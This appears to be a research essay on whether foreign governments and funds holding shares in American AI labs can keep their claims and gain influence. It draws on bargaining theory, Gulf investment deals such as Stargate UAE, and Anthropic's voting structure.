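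The companies could provide the money themselves. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, they would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues doubt that many companies would volunteer. Such a promise can make it harder to raise money well before any windfall arrives. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to its non-profit parent, but by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors.

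Taxation could raise more. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a global fund that would draw on levies on AI revenue and chips, and could also acquire stock directly, for example through a tax that companies pay in shares. The fund would pay citizens a dividend at the state, national or even global level. But the US government is best placed to collect such a tax from American labs, and US politicians have mostly focused on benefiting Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to give Americans 50% ownership of the biggest AI companies. The bill would create a fund of about $7 trillion, according to the investor and law professor Winston Ma in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. Existing shareholders, including foreign funds, would bear much of the cost.

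### Who would control the company

One reader of Bostrom's paper, who had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, objected that open investment would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in this reader's view had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that they had invested under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains. Under his model, governments could still tax them more heavily, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Only rates approaching 100% would be confiscatory and incompatible with the model.

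That leaves a wide range of tax rates open to dispute. If the United States promised not to impose confiscatory taxes and then took 70% of a lab's profits, foreign shareholders would say it had broken its promise, but the government could deny it. A pledge would need to name a maximum rate to be of much use to those shareholders.

Another reader pointed out that companies often favour whoever runs them, and that the builders of a superintelligence could make it serve themselves at the expense of other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He added that both the company and the government could veto a dangerous project at a regulated private lab, while only the government could veto a project it ran itself. This is a reasonable defence of companies against government projects, but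 a weaker one for foreign shareholders, who control neither veto.

Even widely held companies can have concentrated votes. The American asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, because in both cases many people let a few decide for them. But unlike voters, who can remove a representative, investors who dislike how a fund votes can usually only move their money elsewhere.

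Owning shares may also change how a government regulates. The British magazine Prospect warns that a state with large holdings in AI companies has a strong reason to want them to succeed and less reason to regulate them aggressively. Prospect was discussing the United States, but a foreign government that owned part of an American lab would face the same temptation. It might hesitate to set strict rules for its own market if they would lower the value of its shares.

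## The case that the home state can take the claim back

Bostrom's model relies on a much more powerful United States keeping its pledges. Sceptics doubt that it would, even if US officials are sincere today. Their arguments come from the study of war and business contracts, and most predate the first AI labs.

### Promises made before a shift in power

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off. One of its answers is that a rising state can't credibly promise to restrain itself later. If states A and B divide something valuable every year, and A will soon be stronger, B would accept a permanent division based on the present balance of power. But once A is stronger, it can demand more, and B will have to give way or fight a war that it is by then more likely to lose. B may therefore choose to fight today, even if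 it never expects A to attack, because it fears the terms that A will be able to demand in peacetime.

The two states in this model understand each other's motives perfectly, so more candour wouldn't help them. Fearon's example is Europe in 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise that it would never endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans. But nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger, so it wasn't worth proposing.

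Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Let *T* be the value of everything the two sides will divide, now and later. Let *M₁* and *M₂* be what the rising and the declining side could each secure by force today, and *M₁′* what the rising side could secure one period later. Both sides give the next period a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, compared with the present. Bargaining breaks down when

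δ*M₁′* − *M₁* > *T* − (*M₁* + *M₂*).

In a simple case, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. The left side of the inequality measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two sides save by not fighting. So if war would destroy 20% of the prize, the declining side prefers to fight when the rising side's chance of winning would go up by more than 25 percentage points.

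If power shifts slowly, the rising side can pay its partner for years while it still has reason to, but in a fast shift nearly all the promised payments fall due after that reason has gone. Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the obstacles to a binding promise, and it applies directly to American pledges about AI. The constitutional protection of property is harder for Congress to escape.

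*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Foreign shareholders' governments have milder options than war, such as withholding chips or capital, or building their own AI, but they face the same limit on what the leader can credibly promise. If it became clear that in five years the United States could keep 98% of the gains from AI whatever other countries did, any promise to leave them more than 2% would depend on American law and goodwill.

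Fearon thought the problem would ease if a rising state could transfer some of the sources of its new strength. By an old custom, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which he interprets as reducing the rivals' incentive to attack. A share in a lab is a weak substitute because it transfers money, which buys chips and models only if someone will sell them. Forethought's plan to put half of an international project's computing power outside the United States is much closer to the kind of transfer Fearon meant.

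### After the money is spent

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift between companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and called it an "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his argument. Before a foreign mining company invests, for example, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers it good terms. Once it has built the mine, it can't take the mine away, and local firms gradually learn enough to replace the company. If the mine also turns out to be much more profitable than expected, and the profits go abroad, the government starts to regard the original terms as too generous. It may then raise taxes or take the mine.

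In his last book (1998), Vernon summed up the government's attitude once the investor has arrived as "What have you done for me lately?" Eden (2000) reports in *The realist adjusts the sails* that Vernon also thought bilateral investment treaties promised little and were easy to breach. That is a problem for Bostrom, who would like the United States to write its pledges into treaties as well as statutes.

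A state fund that buys new shares in a lab has the most bargaining power just before it pays. Once the lab has spent the money on chips and salaries, the fund can't get it back. AI investments could also easily turn out far more profitable than anyone expected, and the bargains Vernon described were most at risk when that happened.

But Vernon's theory did less well outside mining and oil. Eden and colleagues report much weaker results for manufacturers and for investments in developed countries, and Andersson notes that governments had almost stopped nationalizing foreign subsidiaries by the 1980s. Manufacturers could often protect themselves by continuing to supply technology that the government wanted. Foreign carmakers in Mexico, for example, gained bargaining power after they arrived, as local firms came to depend on them and the government hoped for more technology.

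This exception doesn't help most foreign holders of AI shares, because the American lab has the technology and the investor mainly supplies money. TSMC is much better placed, since American labs will want its next generation of chips regardless of how they treated its last investment. That need probably protects its Anthropic shares.

Unlike a mine, listed shares can usually be sold quickly. A fund that saw trouble coming could get most of its money out, unless a lock-up prevented it or many other foreign holders were selling too. That makes the shares a safer investment, but a fund that sold would give up its claim on AI's profits, perhaps just before they became large.

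### Who holds the hostage

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) discusses how people make promises believable. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because otherwise people would be reluctant to lend to it or sign contracts with it. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but can't trust him not to go to the police. The prisoner could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. The evidence of that crime serves as a hostage, which the prisoner provides because the kidnapper doubts his promise.

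A hostage usually comes from the party whose promise is in doubt, but foreign shares in an American lab reverse this. The doubted promise is that of the United States, yet the investor provides the hostage and gets no American property that it could seize in return. Schelling mentions that rival companies may exchange shares to support an agreement, but in an exchange each side gives something up. A one-way purchase binds the United States only if it would lose something by voiding the shares.

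The economist Oliver Williamson developed the idea in a 1983 article, which he reworked in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In his model, a supplier must pay for special equipment before it knows whether the buyer will complete the order. Suppose the equipment costs $10 and making the product costs another $30. The product's value to the buyer will turn out to be anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even. If the buyer agrees to forfeit $10 when it cancels, the supplier can charge $40. The buyer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50, even though it sometimes loses the $10.

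A party whose promise is in doubt can benefit from giving a hostage, meaning an asset it would lose if it broke the promise. The United States might get foreign capital on better terms by offering one, such as the overseas data centres in Bostrom's proposal. It could also leave a deposit with a neutral country, which would pay the money to foreign shareholders if the United States voided their shares. But a deposit large enough to protect the shares today might be far too small if the labs became much more valuable.

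Williamson also saw that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it, perhaps by inventing a breach of the agreement. He imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage to prove his good faith. The king should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. By this standard, shares in a frontier lab make a poor hostage for a foreign government to give, because they would be just as valuable to Americans.

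Williamson's remedy for this temptation is mutual exposure, in which each side invests in assets that lose much of their value if the relationship ends. Each side keeps its own assets, so neither can seize the other's. In AI, a Gulf fund might own shares in an American lab while the lab owns a data centre in the Gulf, although the local government could also seize the building.

Foreign holders could also protect one another. *Greif, Milgrom, and Weingast*, a set of class notes on an economic history paper by those three scholars, explains why medieval rulers encouraged merchants to form guilds. A guild could organize a boycott if the ruler cheated its members, so merchants had more reason to trust him, and trade increased. GIC, MGX, SoftBank and others could similarly agree to stop investing in the United States if its government voided any member's stake. No such agreement is publicly known.

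### When voiding the shares would pay

Suppose foreign holders own a fraction *s* of a lab worth *V*. The United States voids their shares, by cancelling them or giving them to Americans, and pays compensation of *K*. The decision costs the country *L* in other ways, such as lost investment and retaliation. Voiding pays in money when

*sV* − *K* > *L*.

The table gives illustrative figures for *sV* − *K*, the gain before those other costs, with a 5% foreign stake. The lower value of *V* is roughly Anthropic's value at its November offer price, and the higher one is hypothetical.

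| Value of the lab | Value of the 5% stake | Gain with no compensation | Gain with half compensation | Gain with full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $75 billion | $37.5 billion | None |
| $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $750 billion | None |

If *L* were $200 billion and the United States voided the stake without compensation, it would lose $125 billion at the lower company value and gain $1.3 trillion at the higher one. It would break even if the company were worth $4 trillion.

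But *L*, the cost of voiding the stake, would probably also change. Part of it is the loss of foreign investment, which matters while labs are raising very large sums. A lab that could pay for its chips out of its own profits would lose little if foreign funds stopped buying new shares. *L* could therefore fall in the same years that the stake became most valuable.

Other parts of *L* don't depend on the labs' need for capital. Foreign investors also lend to the US government, and might charge more if they trusted American property law less. If they and other lenders demanded half a percentage point more on $30 trillion of federal debt, the extra interest would eventually reach $150 billion a year. Ten years of that would cancel a gain of $1.5 trillion. A sceptic could answer that a government with such valuable companies to tax might need to borrow less.

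The condition also treats the United States as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning helps it stay in office and keep a larger share of what remains. Similarly, an administration might void foreign shares to pay for something popular before an election and leave its successors with the higher borrowing costs. An administration could therefore void the shares even when *L* was larger than the gain.

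If the government pays full compensation, *K* equals *sV*, and voiding the shares leaves the country as a whole worse off by *L*. With no financial motive, a government would void the shares only for control, for example to stop a rival state from influencing the lab or as part of taking over the whole company.

However, compensation is full only if the government pays what the shares are really worth. If officials learned of a breakthrough before investors did, they could pay the market price of $75 billion for shares that would soon be worth $1.5 trillion. The government would then once again have a financial motive to take the shares.

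### Would American shareholders defend foreign ones?

Bostrom expects influential American shareholders to resist confiscation. Whether they would have a financial reason to resist depends on what happens to the foreigners' shares.

If the government cancelled the foreign-held shares, every remaining share would represent a larger part of the company. Cancelling 5% of the shares would raise the value of the rest by about 5.3% if the company lost no value. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, would then gain about $11.5 billion if Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion. The remaining shareholders would lose money only if the cancellation reduced the company's value by a larger percentage than the foreign stake, which is 5% in this example.

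This creates a problem for Bostrom's plan, because Americans would gain more from cancelling a large foreign stake than a small one. It seems quite possible that a confiscation would lower the company's value by 5%, which would wipe out the gain from cancelling a 5% foreign stake, so American owners might well defend one. But if foreigners owned half the company, cancelling their shares would double everyone else's share of it, and the remaining owners would gain unless the company lost more than half its value.

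American owners would have more reason to object if the government kept the shares, since they would get none of the gain and their own shares might still fall in price. They might also worry that their shares would be taken next. Congress could reassure them by limiting the law to foreign holders, or to holders from certain countries. But such a law could still hurt Americans who own part of a foreign holder. An American pension fund that owned SoftBank stock, for example, would lose money if Washington voided SoftBank's stake in OpenAI.

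There is some historical evidence that local allies help foreign investors get compensation when a state takes their assets. Eden and colleagues describe a study by Theodore Moran of two American copper companies that Chile nationalized in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and received nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing. Two companies are a very small sample, and even Kennecott lost its mines. Foreign funds with influential American co-investors might also lose their stakes and receive only compensation.

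### How fast AI would have to advance

Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because each side values future deals more than what it could gain by cheating now. Suppose continued foreign investment is worth $20 billion a year to the United States, and voiding a $75 billion stake would end that investment. Voiding the stake would cost the country $200 billion if American labs need the investment for ten more years, but only $40 billion if they need it for two, so it would pay only in the second case.

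If progress is slow, foreign holders also have time to test American promises. Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaves before it risks more. A fund could buy shares in stages and stop if Washington began to treat foreign holders badly. It could also collect dividends, if the lab paid any, or sell some shares along the way. If a lab's value went from $1.5 trillion to $30 trillion within a year or two, the fund would have learned little about how the United States behaves when that much money is at stake.

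A more valuable lab may have more to lose, so rapid progress alone doesn't prove the sceptics right. If 40% of the $30 trillion lab's value came from sales to foreign customers, a complete boycott could cost it up to $12 trillion, eight times the value of the 5% stake. *L* would have risen along with *V*, and voiding the shares would be a very bad deal.

The sceptics therefore also need to assume that other countries couldn't carry out such a boycott. That is plausible if no other country's labs can offer a comparable product, since a boycott might then hurt customers more than the lab. In Forethought's extreme scenario, where the leader can disarm everyone else, foreign retaliation would barely hurt it, and the shares would have little protection beyond American law and Americans' willingness to obey it. If several countries had comparable AI, or American labs still depended on Taiwanese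 chips, foreign governments could still punish a seizure.

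## The case that stakes buy influence beyond the shares

The sceptics' calculation compares the value of the foreign shares with the cost of voiding them. Gulf investors and American security critics agree on little else, but both think a foreign government gets much more than shares for its money. Gulf officials and funds treat a shareholding as one part of a wider relationship that also includes chips, data centres and commercial contracts. The American critics object to that relationship because they think it brings influence.

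### Shares as one part of a package

According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), the Gulf states invested in American technology companies for two decades, but their stakes brought them little technology and did little for industry at home. They now want part of the AI industry on their own territory.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have stated goals that gains on shares alone would not meet. Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE wants 40% by 2031, as Hancock reports. GDP measures what a country produces at home, so a gain on Anthropic shares adds nothing to it directly. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants 6.6 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2034. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. MGX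 is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets across every layer of AI technology, as Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports.

In Abu Dhabi the same few people control most parts of the package. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who chairs MGX, also controls G42. A lab that asks MGX for money may therefore also be dealing with him over a data centre or a government contract. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed in the emirate on November 2, 2026. Under one, Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to find and assess investments. Under another, a G42 subsidiary will spend five years bringing the models to businesses, schools and government offices.

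Supporters say the United States benefits too. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the Gulf "an external accelerator" for American AI because the region can build quickly and on a large scale.

### Stargate UAE

The largest piece of the package is Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, on a campus that could eventually reach 5 gigawatts. It is the Emirati counterpart to Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

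G42 is building the site through its subsidiary Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* lists Nvidia as the supplier of AI systems, Cisco as the supplier of networking and security, and SoftBank as a backer. The first gigawatt will cost about $30 billion.

None of this capacity is confirmed to be running yet. The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026, and in mid-November *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026) still reported that they were due before the end of the year. *Stargate UAE progress* (The National, 2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years.

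War has since complicated the plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, found that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and are considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

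### What a data centre gives its host

Unlike shares in a Delaware company, a building in Abu Dhabi is subject to Emirati law. If the United States froze MGX's shares, the UAE could take over the site, cut off its electricity or refuse entry to OpenAI's staff without going to an American court. This gives the UAE a way to retaliate and comes close to the mutual exposure that Williamson recommended.

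The UAE's power to seize the site gives it less leverage than the $30 billion price suggests. G42 is building the site and received American permission to buy chips for it, so the UAE would largely be seizing assets its own company had paid for. The American partners would lose computing capacity and income. OpenAI announced the American Stargate in January 2025 and soon set a target of 10 gigawatts for it. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal 2% of that target, and the full gigawatt equals 10%.

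A seized data centre would also lose value quickly. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and the UAE would need American licences to replace them with new Nvidia models. The UAE also depends on the United States for defence, and Al Dhafra Air Base, near the site, hosts American troops. The UAE could therefore use the data centre to retaliate against a limited American measure, such as a freeze on one fund's shares. The data centre would be much less useful in a complete break between the two countries, because the UAE would lose its supply of new chips and American military protection.

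Hosting the chips also does not entitle the UAE to use them as it likes. When it announced the campus in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce said that the computing capacity was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also promised strict measures to prevent diversion of the technology. But possession could matter more than these promises in a crisis. OpenAI already runs a service for the Abu Dhabi government on chips inside the UAE, which probably puts usable model weights there. Physical possession makes the site valuable to Abu Dhabi as leverage against the United States, which is also why American critics see it as a security risk.

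### SoftBank as a partner

SoftBank has combined ownership and partnership more fully than any Gulf fund. It holds OpenAI shares, co-founded Stargate and backs the project in Abu Dhabi. When the partners launched Stargate in January 2025, SoftBank took responsibility for the venture's finances, OpenAI took responsibility for its operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. The next month SoftBank said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its group companies.

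SoftBank's 13% stake is thus only one of several reasons for OpenAI to listen to it. But SoftBank has put so much money into OpenAI that it can't easily threaten to walk away, because anything that hurt OpenAI would hurt SoftBank's own shareholders. And unlike the UAE, SoftBank has no territory, electricity policy or army to bargain with. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, which were large investors in SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund in 2017, now back AI companies directly.

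### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In a leaked message of July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one of the clearest accounts of how investors might gain influence without votes. The message explained why Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes much of his reasoning. He put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and thought it would be substantially harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier without it. He accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators" and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

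Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He tried to reconcile that view with accepting the investment by limiting what the investors would get. The American Bazaar reports that he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", which would leave Anthropic in control of its decisions.

He also saw how that limit might fail. He wrote that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give an investor "some soft power", making its requests a bit harder to resist later. Even without a threat, a lab that expects to need another $10 billion next year might avoid annoying the fund most likely to provide it. American reviews of foreign investment concentrate on formal rights such as board seats and access to technology, so they could easily miss this kind of influence.

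The memo is good evidence that a lab's leader took the danger seriously, but it was a prediction made before the Qatari and MGX money arrived. No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has changed a decision at Anthropic.

Members of Congress have worried more about technology reaching China through the Gulf. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its links to Chinese companies. That July, two other Republican committee chairmen asked for an intelligence assessment of G42 before its partnership with Microsoft went further.

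The United States used its control over the supply of chips to influence the Emirati investor G42, but got only part of what it wanted. After secret negotiations with the Commerce Department, G42 gave up its investments in Chinese technology firms and removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its data centres. But Phenomenal World notes that G42's stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, and that the UAE continued to work with China on 5G, drones and military technology.

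### Chips, investment and political money

The UAE's investments, its purchases from a Trump family business and the chip approvals it received came close together. The table lists the main events, mostly as Phenomenal World reports them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | MGX invests in OpenAI |
| January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm led by the Trump and Witkoff families, for $500 million |
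| March 2025 | The UAE pledges to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years |
| May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use its digital currency for a $2 billion deal; two weeks later Trump visits the Gulf, withdraws a Biden-era limit on chip exports and announces the Abu Dhabi campus |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department clears G42 to buy tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips |
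| May 2026 | The first Nvidia chips for the campus arrive |

Part of this was an open bargain. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for chips and other American technology. OpenAI announced the two investments together in *Introducing Stargate UAE* and said it had worked closely with the US government on the agreement.

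The flow of Emirati money to World Liberty is also documented, but the claim that it bought chip approvals is only an allegation. MGX bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in World Liberty's dollar-backed currency, which let World Liberty earn interest on the dollars behind it. Phenomenal World wrongly describes the $2 billion as capital committed to World Liberty. In May 2025, Senators Jeff Merkley and Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, asked the government's ethics office to investigate the deal. The timing justifies an investigation, but Phenomenal World cites no evidence that anyone agreed to exchange money for chips.

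The administration had other reasons to approve the exports, including supporting Nvidia's sales and keeping the Gulf away from Chinese suppliers. Saudi Arabia, which had no known stake in World Liberty, received permission for up to 35,000 advanced chips in the same month as the UAE. That comparison isn't decisive, because a Saudi developer has licensed the Trump name for property projects.

The open bargain is also weak evidence about the influence of lab shares, because the UAE promised to pay for American data centres. Mubadala and MGX had both bought lab shares in 2024, but the UAE still did not get the chips it wanted. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the rule that limited chip exports to the UAE and most other countries. Anthropic publicly supported that rule in April 2025, when an Emirati state fund was among its shareholders. At least in that case, the shareholding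 did not stop a lab from lobbying against a shareholder's interests.

### Do state funds invest for political reasons?

Research on sovereign wealth funds can test some of these claims, though most of it predates the AI labs' large funding rounds. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compares 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by state funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors over the same period, using the same buyer and target countries. The measure is the abnormal return, which is how much the company's share price moved around the announcement of each purchase beyond what would normally be expected.

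Share prices rose by 0.84% on average when a state fund invested and by 4.82% when a private investor did. Much of the gap arose because state funds typically chose larger, more profitable companies. After adjusting for differences in companies and deals, the researchers still found that prices rose 1.31 percentage points less when a state fund invested, a difference of more than $60 million per investment. Over the next three years, profitability and sales growth worsened at the companies state funds had chosen, relative to those private investors had chosen.

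There are two plausible reasons why a state fund's investment would be less valuable to other shareholders than a private investor's. The fund might push the company towards political goals, or it might be so anxious to avoid controversy that it never challenges bad managers. Bortolotti and colleagues found larger discounts when funds under strict government control bought bigger stakes, and when funds took board seats. Discounts were smaller for more independent funds, such as Norway's. This pattern supports the political explanation, but the study measured prices and company performance and did not observe any government giving orders.

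MGX, which is chaired by a national security adviser, resembles the politically controlled funds in the study. But the discount was largest for big stakes and board seats, and the state funds' reported or likely holdings in the labs are small. *Taming Leviathan*, a later paper by Bortolotti, Fotak and Giacomo Loss, finds that funds from undemocratic countries can reduce the discount by showing that they will be passive. Amodei's demand for purely financial investment fits that finding.

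*Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) examined where state funds invest, using a two-stage statistical model that separates whether a fund invests in a country from how much it invests. Political relations mattered mainly for whether a fund invested. The funds preferred countries with which their governments had weaker relations, the opposite of what earlier research on companies investing abroad had suggested.

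*SWFs invest differently in offshore private equity* describes a related study by Sofia Johan, Knill and Mauck, which covered 19 state funds and 424 companies between 1991 and 2010. Where political relations were weak, the funds were more likely to choose private companies over listed ones. This is consistent with governments using investment to build relationships they lack, but the results don't show that relations improved afterwards. They also fit the investments in AI labs poorly, because Singapore and the UAE were already close American partners when their funds bought in.

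The most direct evidence on political influence concerns campaign contributions. *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) used federal records and investment data from 2005 to 2014 to compare American companies' contributions before and after a state fund invested. Newswise lists Qatar, Singapore and the UAE among the funds' home countries. State funds tended to choose companies already active in campaign finance, and those companies' contributions rose after the investment. The funds' preference for such companies grew after 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies to spend more freely on elections.

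American law bars foreign governments from contributing to campaigns, so a company they partly own could be a useful substitute. But the companies might have increased their contributions anyway, for instance because they were growing or faced new regulation. The change after 2010 makes it less likely that the funds' choice of companies was a coincidence, but it doesn't show that the funds told those companies what to do with the money.

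### Once labs can raise money from the public

Amodei's worry about soft power depended on capital being scarce, but Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 brought in about $117.6 billion. Semafor reported in June that the company was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing. At that rate the money would last almost eight years, though Anthropic's costs are probably rising fast. The company would have little reason to worry if a Gulf fund now threatened to skip its next share sale.

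An investor that threatens to withhold money can extract concessions worth no more than the cost of replacing that money. Suppose OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, wants to raise $30 billion, and without MGX it would have to sell its shares 5% more cheaply to raise the full sum. Its existing owners would lose about $1.5 billion, so OpenAI shouldn't make any concession to MGX that would cost them more. If nobody else would provide the money, MGX could ask for far more, because OpenAI would otherwise have to give up whatever it had planned to build.

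OpenAI is still private and still negotiating with Gulf investors. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the company was seeking $30 billion. In November, the day after OpenAI signed its four agreements in Abu Dhabi, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) put the possible round at $20 billion to $30 billion. One would expect this timing if the money and contracts came as a package, although OpenAI has ordinary commercial reasons to want the customers.

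No single fund dominated the supply of money, even before Anthropic's listing. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX's new $49 billion fund equals about 12% of that, and any money it puts into chips and data centres won't be available for labs.

State funds could regain leverage in a slump. Public investors can lose interest in AI quickly, while a lab must keep paying for computing. Gulf funds were an important source of cash for Silicon Valley after the 2008 financial crisis, and a fund with no need to sell for decades could be one of the few large buyers left in the next crisis. A lab that had spent its reserves might then accept conditions it would reject today.

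A lab also still needs electricity, building sites and foreign customers after it lists. The UAE can still offer all of these, and it can bargain with Washington as well as with the labs. Its pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of its GDP, so there is good reason to doubt that it will invest the whole sum. But a president who has announced the pledge as a personal success may not want the UAE to withdraw it, even if American labs no longer need the money.

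## Whether foreign holders can vote, appoint directors or see inside the labs

Foreign holders have very few votes, and the influence that Gulf investors hope for rarely depends on them. Seven founders control the general shareholder vote at Anthropic, Elon Musk controls it at SpaceX, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board. Foreign holders could not realistically change this by buying more ordinary shares.

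### Anthropic's five classes of stock

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of stock that separate the right to profits from the right to choose directors.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon, Google and TSMC Partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
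| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic and is meant to keep the company to its stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

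Shareholders have no part in choosing the trustees, who pick most of the board. According to Zinner, the sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the US government on national security. The trustees are probably more sympathetic to Washington than to foreign governments.

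*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management. But the trust and the founders' company together elect every director, so anyone who held their two shares, including a government that had seized them, would control the board.

### What a fund could do with 2% of the Class A votes

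A foreign fund with 2% of the Class A votes would have about 1% of the general vote, because all Class A shares together carry 49.9% of it. The fund could use that 1% in the election of three directors but would have no vote on the other four.

The fund would need about $18 billion at the offer price to get even this far. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, and at least a third of them are Class N, which leaves roughly 11 billion Class A shares. Two per cent of those is about 220 million shares. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, slightly more than the fund would hold.

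The fund couldn't outvote the founders even with allies. If holders cast every Class A share against the founders' Class F share, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. In practice the founders would also vote their own Class A shares, about 15% of the class, which would give them about 58% of the general vote and all other Class A holders about 42%. Amazon and Google own 28% of the company between them but couldn't change the result, because their shares are Class N. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

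Anthropic can issue as many new Class A shares as its charter allows without reducing the founders' 50.1%. The founders also keep that majority as they sell or give away their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Two events could weaken it:

- **The founders disagree.** If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The fund would then effectively have 2% of the whole general vote instead of 1%.
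- **The founders leave.** The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors by themselves, but the trust would still elect four, and its share has no expiry date.

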